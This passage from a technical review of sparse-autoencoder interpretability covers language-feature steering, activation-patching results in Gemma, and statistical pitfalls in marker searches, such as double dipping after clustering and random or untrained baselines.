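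Deng and colleagues used their features to decide when to apply a steering vector, which they computed from the difference between a model's average activations in two languages. They added the vector only to tokens on which the original language's top two features were active. The task was to continue a text in a different language. They applied this gated version to three layers and compared it with an ungated vector applied to one layer, because the ungated vector got worse with more layers. The gated version had a higher success rate in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and did less damage to other languages in 25. Its success rates ranged from 72% to 97%. This is a practical use for a marker, but the feature only has to detect the language, and the vector that changes the output is computed from text labelled by language.

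Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B without a prompt, generating 100 texts per language at each steering strength. One text generated without steering began with an English request for Python code. When they amplified the Spanish features, a similar request switched to Spanish partway through. In some steered programs, the comments and strings were in the target language while the Python keywords stayed in English.

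Stronger steering produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent text. GPT-4.1 judged the outputs by lenient criteria. A single meaningful word or word part from a language other than English counted as a change, and a text that mixed two languages could still count as coherent.

Two other demonstrations are too small to give a success rate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show the effect of steering a Spanish feature on three prompts. Their program offers steering as an optional test but doesn't use it to rank descriptions by default. The researcher who clustered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations with k-means replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards a cluster's centre. In one example, the cluster for "org" in Java imports made the model import an "org" package instead of a "java" one. In the other, the cluster for full stops made it start a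 new sentence. Replacing a whole activation changes all the information in it, so these examples give little evidence about which part mattered.

For harmful content, interventions on internal features have changed whether models refuse requests.

### A signal for English that sparse features miss

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a language signal that clearly affects the output but that SAE features could not reproduce. They studied translation in the pretrained Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using texts that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They inserted an activation from the successful run, called the donor, into the failing run at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time and only for the first step of the output.

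A donor activation contains information about both the text and the target language. Qian and Scherrer used four kinds of donor to separate the two:

| Donor | What happens to the activation in the failing run | What the donor supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Replaced with one from the successful translation of the same text | The right content and the donor's target language |
| Shuffled | Replaced with one from the successful translation of a different text | The wrong content and the same target language |
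| Mean | Replaced with the average over successful runs, rescaled to a normal length | The target language without any particular content |
| Mean difference | Kept, with the average difference between successful and failing runs added | A single direction |

If all four donors work, a single direction shared by every text is enough, but if only the matched donor works, the model depends on the content.

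In six of the comparisons, the donor's target language was English and the failing run's was not. Across 980 texts, Qian and Scherrer measured how much closer each donor brought the output to the correct English translation, on a 0-to-100 score of character and word overlap. The four donors improved the score by 6 to 8 points at layer 15 and by 28 to 32 points at layer 16, where the matched donor did no better than the shuffled one. The signal for English at this depth therefore seems to act like a single direction.

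The content of the text began to matter at layer 17, where the matched donor beat the shuffled one by 4.4 points in comparisons with the same target language in both runs. The method can therefore detect an effect of content, which makes the tie at layer 16 more convincing.

Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the same switch with SAE features from Gemma Scope 2. They ranked the features, checked by hand that they were related to the right languages, and kept three to seven per layer. They subtracted the features for the original language, added the ones for English, or did both. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. The SAE features left the share at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or an intervention four times as strong made no difference.

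They also measured how much of the English direction the features could reproduce. If $r$ is the mean-difference direction and the columns of $X$ are the directions of the 50 top-ranked features, the share is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta} \lVert r - X\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The average was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15, then rose to 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features fit the direction worst at layers 15 and 16, where the direction begins to control the output.

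Still, 0.54 is well above the roughly 0.02 that fifty random directions would capture in this model's 2,560-dimensional activations. The best combination of the 50 features at layer 16 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.73 with the full direction. Adding that combination, scaled to the same length, would be a more direct test than adding features chosen for their relation to a language.

### What the reconstruction error could hide

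An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and changing its features can't affect the part it leaves out. Qian and Scherrer therefore caution that their result doesn't rule out a sparse representation of the English signal. A different dictionary or way of choosing features might reveal one.

In Gemma, the reconstruction error was 4% to 10% of the activation's length. Such an error can be large relative to the differences between activations, because activations in the residual stream share a large component. If two languages differed by 20% of an activation's length, for example, a 10% error would be half as large as that difference.

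In another experiment, Qian and Scherrer took the matched donor at layer 16 and removed the contributions of all features active in fewer than 90% of the donor runs. The output still switched to English at least as often as before. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features made the switch less frequent in most comparisons. The signal must therefore remain in the features active in nearly all donor runs, in the reconstruction error, or in both.

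The results from the other two models are inconclusive. In Qwen3.5 9B, the donors switched 50% to 79% of outputs to English while the SAE features switched almost none, but the SAEs' errors were 27% to 55% of the activation's length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the errors were 45% to 74%, and Qian and Scherrer didn't attempt the feature test. The donor findings don't depend on an SAE, and the order of events was the same in all three models, although the change was more gradual in Llama.

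### A sparse distinction that doesn't change the output

At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the direction separating two closely related languages, both for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and for Ukrainian and Russian. By this measure, the features make the languages very easy to tell apart, but changing those features at the last token did not change the output language.

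Like the features, the full matched donor failed, switching only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without any intervention. When Qian and Scherrer used a donor whose target was English at the same layer, 76% of outputs switched. The last token can therefore still influence the output language at this depth, but apparently not the choice between two closely related languages.

The model may be identifying the target language from other tokens. Each prompt names the language and includes five example translations into it, and the intervention leaves those examples unchanged. Nynorsk and Swedish also share many words, so changing the first word of the output may not determine which language the model writes in. Qian and Scherrer warn that a signal with no effect at the last token could act at other positions or across several layers.

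Being able to identify a language from a feature doesn't show that the model uses that feature. A marker could pass every test of coverage and specificity, yet changing it at a particular point in the model could have no effect. A search for sparse markers could also miss a signal that strongly affects the output.

This is compatible with Chou and colleagues' success in steering with single features. For Spanish and French, their steering preserved meaning best at layers 29 to 36 of 42, about 70% to 85% of the model's depth. Qian and Scherrer's sparse distinctions appear at a similar relative depth, while their English signal appears less than halfway through. Chou and colleagues also seem to have steered throughout the text, whereas Qian and Scherrer intervened on one token once. Applying the Nynorsk and Swedish features to every token would show whether the features are ineffective or whether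 intervening on a single token is too little.

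## What the same searches find in noise

A search can return convincing markers even when there is nothing to find. To check for this, researchers run a null control, which is the same search on shuffled labels, artificial data or an untrained model. Rumbelow, for example, shuffled the labels on harmful prompts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no such control for FeatureFinder's markers, but research on statistics and on SAEs indicates what could go wrong.

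### Clusters that differ by construction

FeatureFinder's steps closely follow a standard procedure in single-cell biology. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, cluster the cells, and test which genes differ between clusters. They call these marker genes. In FeatureFinder, prompts take the place of cells and features take the place of genes. An appendix describes the tests as comparing clusters of prompts. In that version, FeatureFinder uses the same activations to form the clusters and to test whether they differ, which statisticians call double dipping.

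Take 200 prompts and one feature whose activations come from a single normal distribution, so there are no groups. An algorithm splits the prompts at the mean. Measured in standard deviations of the whole set, the two halves average 0.80 above and 0.80 below the mean, and the spread within each half is 0.60. Cohen's $d$ is therefore

$$d = \frac{2\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi}} \approx 2.65$$

By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. The rank-sum test is just as misleading. It gives a p-value below $10^{-33}$ because every prompt in the upper half has a higher activation than every prompt in the lower half.

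FeatureFinder clusters on thousands of features at once, so any single feature may be only loosely related to the direction along which the prompts split. If a feature has a correlation of $r$ with that direction, and both are normal, the effect size becomes

$$d = \frac{2r\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1 - 2r^2/\pi}}$$

A correlation of 0.19 is enough to pass FeatureFinder's threshold of 0.3. With 10,000 prompts, the p-value would also be tiny. SAE activations are mostly zero rather than normally distributed, so the exact figures would differ, but clustering would still create differences between groups.

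In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) clustered simulated data with no real groups, and an ordinary test showed a significant difference between clusters 85% to 100% of the time. They also took 60 mouse brain cells that biologists had labelled as a single subtype and clustered them with the Leiden algorithm, using 15 neighbours and a resolution of 0.5, which are FeatureFinder's defaults. The algorithm split the cells into groups of 20 and 40, and the ordinary test gave a p-value of $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$.

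The same thing happened when Chen and Gao used a small language model to turn 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into vectors and divided them into two clusters with k-means. The ordinary p-value was $8.7 \times 10^{-14}$. That is not evidence of real subgroups, though the reviews may contain some that nobody has labelled.

Their own test accounts for the clustering by comparing the observed difference with what we should expect when the algorithm returns these same clusters from a single group. The halves of the split normal distribution are always about 1.6 standard deviations apart, so that difference is no evidence of two groups. The corrected p-values were 0.76 for the brain cells and 0.14 for the reviews. The test could still detect real groups when k-means separated reviews of drugs for birth control, depression and acne, with all three corrected p-values at 0.005 or lower.

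This correction would not be straightforward to apply to FeatureFinder, because the test compares whole vectors rather than single features and assumes roughly normal data. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) provides a test closer to a marker test, but only for k-means and hierarchical clustering. The normality assumption matters too. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) shows that an earlier test of this kind still produces too many false positives in a simulation with log-transformed counts.

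### Why new prompts don't fix the clustering version

Forming clusters on one set of prompts and testing them on another can still produce far too many false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed this problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, using simulated data with no groups. They clustered half of the observations, assigned each of the others to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and ran the test only on that second half.

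We can see why from the split normal distribution. If we draw 200 new activations and divide them at the same point, the halves will again differ by a $d$ of about 2.65. The new activations didn't affect where the boundary lies, but their values still determine which side they fall on.

Shuffling the cluster labels isn't a valid control either. Two random halves of the data have almost the same mean, so the original clusters look well separated by comparison. A valid control has to repeat the clustering on data without groups.

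*ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with artificial data. It generates cells that form a single group but keep each gene's mean and variance and the correlations between genes. It runs the whole procedure on the real and artificial data, then subtracts each gene's artificial score from its real one. If a gene isn't a marker, the difference should be positive about as often as negative, so the number of negative differences shows how many of the positive ones are probably false.

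Song and colleagues compared ClusterDE with Seurat, a widely used program that clusters and tests on the same data. They first simulated cells of a single type, so any reported marker was false. Seurat's false discovery rate was 100% with all five statistical tests they tried, while ClusterDE kept the rate below its 5% target with three of the five. They then used five real datasets, each containing a single cell line. Seurat and two methods designed to avoid this double dipping found thousands of markers, in many cases more than half of all genes. ClusterDE found none in 22 of 25 runs.

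Count splitting, one of the methods that failed, divides each gene's count in a cell into two parts and uses one for clustering and the other for testing. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* reports that it works on simulated data with independent features. Song and colleagues attribute its failure to the correlations between real genes. SAE features are often correlated too, and their activations aren't counts, so something like ClusterDE seems more promising for them. The difficult part would be generating realistic artificial activations.

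### Choosing features with labels

FeatureFinder's operating instructions describe a search based on labels such as "French". These labels don't come from the activations, so grouping prompts by them isn't circular. But choosing the best features and testing them on the same prompts is still double dipping.

Suppose all 16,384 features are noise. About 16 will have an uncorrected p-value below 0.001. If we test those 16 again on the same prompts, all will pass. On new prompts, we would expect about one to pass at the usual 0.05 level. FeatureFinder's correction for multiple testing should remove most such features before its final check. The paper does not mention using new prompts for that check.

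Selecting the top results also makes them look better than they are. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated choosing the largest of many noisy measurements and calculating a standard 90% confidence interval for it. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences, 78% of the time when the differences were medium, and 89% of the time, close to the intended 90%, when they were strong.

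Chance is unlikely to explain many of FeatureFinder's language candidates. With 500 French prompts and 9,500 others, the random error in $d$ has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The largest value among 16,384 noise features would typically be about four times that, or 0.18, which is below FeatureFinder's threshold of 0.3.

That calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but a language model wrote them and may have reused templates. If 500 prompts were 20 templates with 25 trivial variants each, the standard deviation would be about 0.23, and the best noise feature could reach 0.9. The correction for multiple testing wouldn't fix this, because the p-values would be wrong. New prompts would be a good check on labelled markers if they came from different templates.

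Another check is to shuffle the language labels, rerun the search and count the markers. FeatureFinder has an option for this, with 50 shuffles by default, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no results from it. Fifty shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.02, but they would show whether the search routinely finds hundreds of markers for meaningless categories.

A single shuffle could mislead when features are correlated. If 1,000 noise features are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, a search will find one on average. If the features are exact copies of each other, the average is still one, but 999 searches out of 1,000 will find nothing and the other will find all 1,000. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* therefore warns that a large number of hits is not evidence that some must be real, and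 recommends comparing it with the numbers from repeated negative controls. This warning applies to SAE dictionaries because they often contain near-copies.

### SAEs on untrained models

Labels and clusters are only part of the search. The features themselves could be an artefact of the method, and one way to check is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

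| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except the vectors for input and output tokens |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The input vector, which changes every time a token appears |

They trained separate SAEs for layers of every version, mostly on 100 million tokens of general text. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions predicted which highlighted tokens activated the feature.

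In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained one. Reconstruction quality was often similar for trained and random versions. An SAE can therefore produce thousands of features with accurate descriptions from a random model that can't perform any task.

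The control shows that these features depend on each token having a consistent starting vector. A random model still gives the token "small" much the same starting vector every time, and an SAE can learn to recognise it. In the control, "small" gets a new vector each time, so the SAE has nothing consistent to learn. One feature from layer 24 of a re-randomised model was described as responding to nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, often in professional settings, but in all three examples that Heap and colleagues list, it fired only on the word "tasks".

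To measure this, they calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 for a feature that fires only on "tasks" and higher for one that fires on many different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Training therefore produced more complex features, but the description scores did not reflect this.

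An untrained model could have a feature that fires on "le" or on a common Arabic letter, and it would look like a language marker. FeatureFinder's layer 0 search would probably find markers for Arabic and Hebrew, and perhaps for French, in an untrained Gemma. Comparing the number of markers with the number found in the trained model would show how much of FeatureFinder's result depends on what the model learned, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report such a test.

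Even a marker that responds to context may not reflect anything the model learned. When Deng and colleagues put a Spanish sentence before a French noun, the Spanish features became more active on the noun. An untrained attention component also mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, more or less indiscriminately, so it might produce some of the same effect. An untrained model would therefore be a useful control for that experiment too.

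Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily correspond to rare tokens. They also say that high average scores aren't enough to show that SAEs succeed on trained models, though their results don't show that SAEs fail on them.

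### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Most experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's templates in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

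The table gives some of the results. The reconstruction figures are for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for a variant of TopK, at slightly different sparsity levels.

| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Accuracy of the best single feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | not given separately | up to 0.78 |
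| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on the standard tests. This conclusion seems too strong for the soft-frozen baseline. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot. Its encoder is also unconstrained.

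The version with the random decoder is also weak evidence about markers. A marker's activity depends on the encoder, which this version trains normally, so it isn't surprising that its best features detect categories just as well.

The hardest test uses a random encoder. Training can change how strong a match must be for a feature to activate, but not the feature's random template. Even so, the best single feature was right 65% of the time, compared with 70% in a trained SAE and 50% for guessing, so the random templates achieved about three quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a category by accident, and a search using labels will find them. These accuracies are averages over professions, product reviews and news topics as well as natural and programming languages, so the gap for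 languages alone could be different.

A random encoder of the same size is a useful baseline for any labelled marker search. If a search of a trained dictionary finds a French marker with 84% coverage and 99% specificity, researchers should run the same search on the random encoder. If the best random feature does much worse, the result is due to the dictionary's training.

### Which features an SAE recovers

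Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on about 6% of samples, and the rarest on three in a million.

All four types of SAE reconstructed 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the true features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. If each type had found exactly the most frequent features, TopK would have missed those active on less than about 0.09% of samples, and the others would have missed those active on less than about 3%.

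By that standard, Arabic would be a borderline case for TopK, since it makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. The cut-offs for a real model are certainly different, because their SAE wasn't a TopK one and did find an Arabic feature. Still, major languages and common programming languages are frequent in training text, so training favors SAE features that represent them. Requests for dangerous help are much rarer, and an SAE may have no feature for them even if the model does.

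Frequency may also affect which features reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random starting values. With dictionaries of 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

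If SAEs reliably learn the most frequent features, language markers should be among the 30% that recur more often than most features are. Rumbelow found that larger regions in exemplar partitioning were more likely to survive a change in the order of the data, which offers some indirect support. But none of these studies tested whether language markers recur. An easy check would be to train two dictionaries, find the best French marker in each, and measure how often the two markers fire on the same passages.

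Recurrence wouldn't show that a marker is good, because a feature for the word "le" would probably recur in every dictionary, and perhaps in an untrained model as well. A marker that doesn't recur could still be meaningful, since one dictionary may split a category that another represents with a single feature.

### When a random word wins

Unsupervised methods can find a real difference that isn't the one researchers want. The clearest example comes from a search for knowledge. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find out which statements a model believes without using any labels. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$), and looks for a function $p$ of the activations that gives each version a probability of being true. It minimises

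$$\left[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A function that tracks the truth would make both terms small.

Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that almost any other feature would also minimize the loss. Suppose every question contains either the word "banana" or the word "shed". Let $p(x^+)$ be 1 and $p(x^-)$ be 0 when the word is "banana", and the reverse when it is "shed". The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, just as it would be if $p$ tracked truth instead of the choice of word.

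Farquhar and colleagues added one of two random words to film reviews and ran several unsupervised methods meant to detect whether each review was positive. The methods tended to separate the reviews by the added word instead. They concluded that such methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be knowledge.

Languages are probably easier to find than most categories, because the language of a text affects nearly every token and so should often be one of the largest differences in a mixed collection. FeatureFinder uses PCA, which favours large differences by design. Given harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages, it might well return one cluster per language and none for harmful content. A result on languages is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on subtler categories.

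A phrase repeated in a prompt template could have the same effect as "banana". If all the harmful prompts came from one template and all the harmless ones from another, clusters that reflected only the template would still match the labels perfectly.

Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2024. They cluster the activations to find the prominent differences, subtract the differences between clusters, and then search for knowledge. This made the search considerably less sensitive to distractions. Similarly, subtracting each language's average, as Libovický and colleagues did, might make markers of other categories easier to find in multilingual text. But a researcher has to decide what counts as a distraction, which again requires knowledge of the categories.

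### Structure in the text or in the model

A more general objection is that text already falls into clusters, and an SAE may do little more than find them. French words occur with other French words, and Python keywords with other Python keywords. Any system that consistently turns tokens into vectors will preserve some of this clustering.

Heap and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model. Suppose each input is a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how active each feature is and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies the input by any matrix $W$, even a random one, produces

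$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same. An SAE trained on the output could find the same features as one trained on the input, and neither would show that the layer had learned anything.

Random networks may also add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs from a few features more easily than the original vectors. The same happened when they passed random numbers through the network. The researchers did not determine how much of their result comes from the text and how much from the network.

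The objection matters a great deal for claims about what a model represents, but not much for someone who only wants a French detector, because a feature that tracks clusters in the text can still detect French. The best way to tell whether a feature reflects the text or what the model has learned is to keep the text the same and change the model.

Some of the existing evidence passes that test. The Hindi and Urdu vectors in Llama 3.1 8B are very close together, although the two languages use different scripts. A model with random weights would not be expected to produce this result, because it would treat the two languages' tokens as unrelated. Rumbelow's comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is even closer to a proper control. Harmful prompts separated much better after tuning, and clusters in the text can't explain the improvement because the text didn't change.
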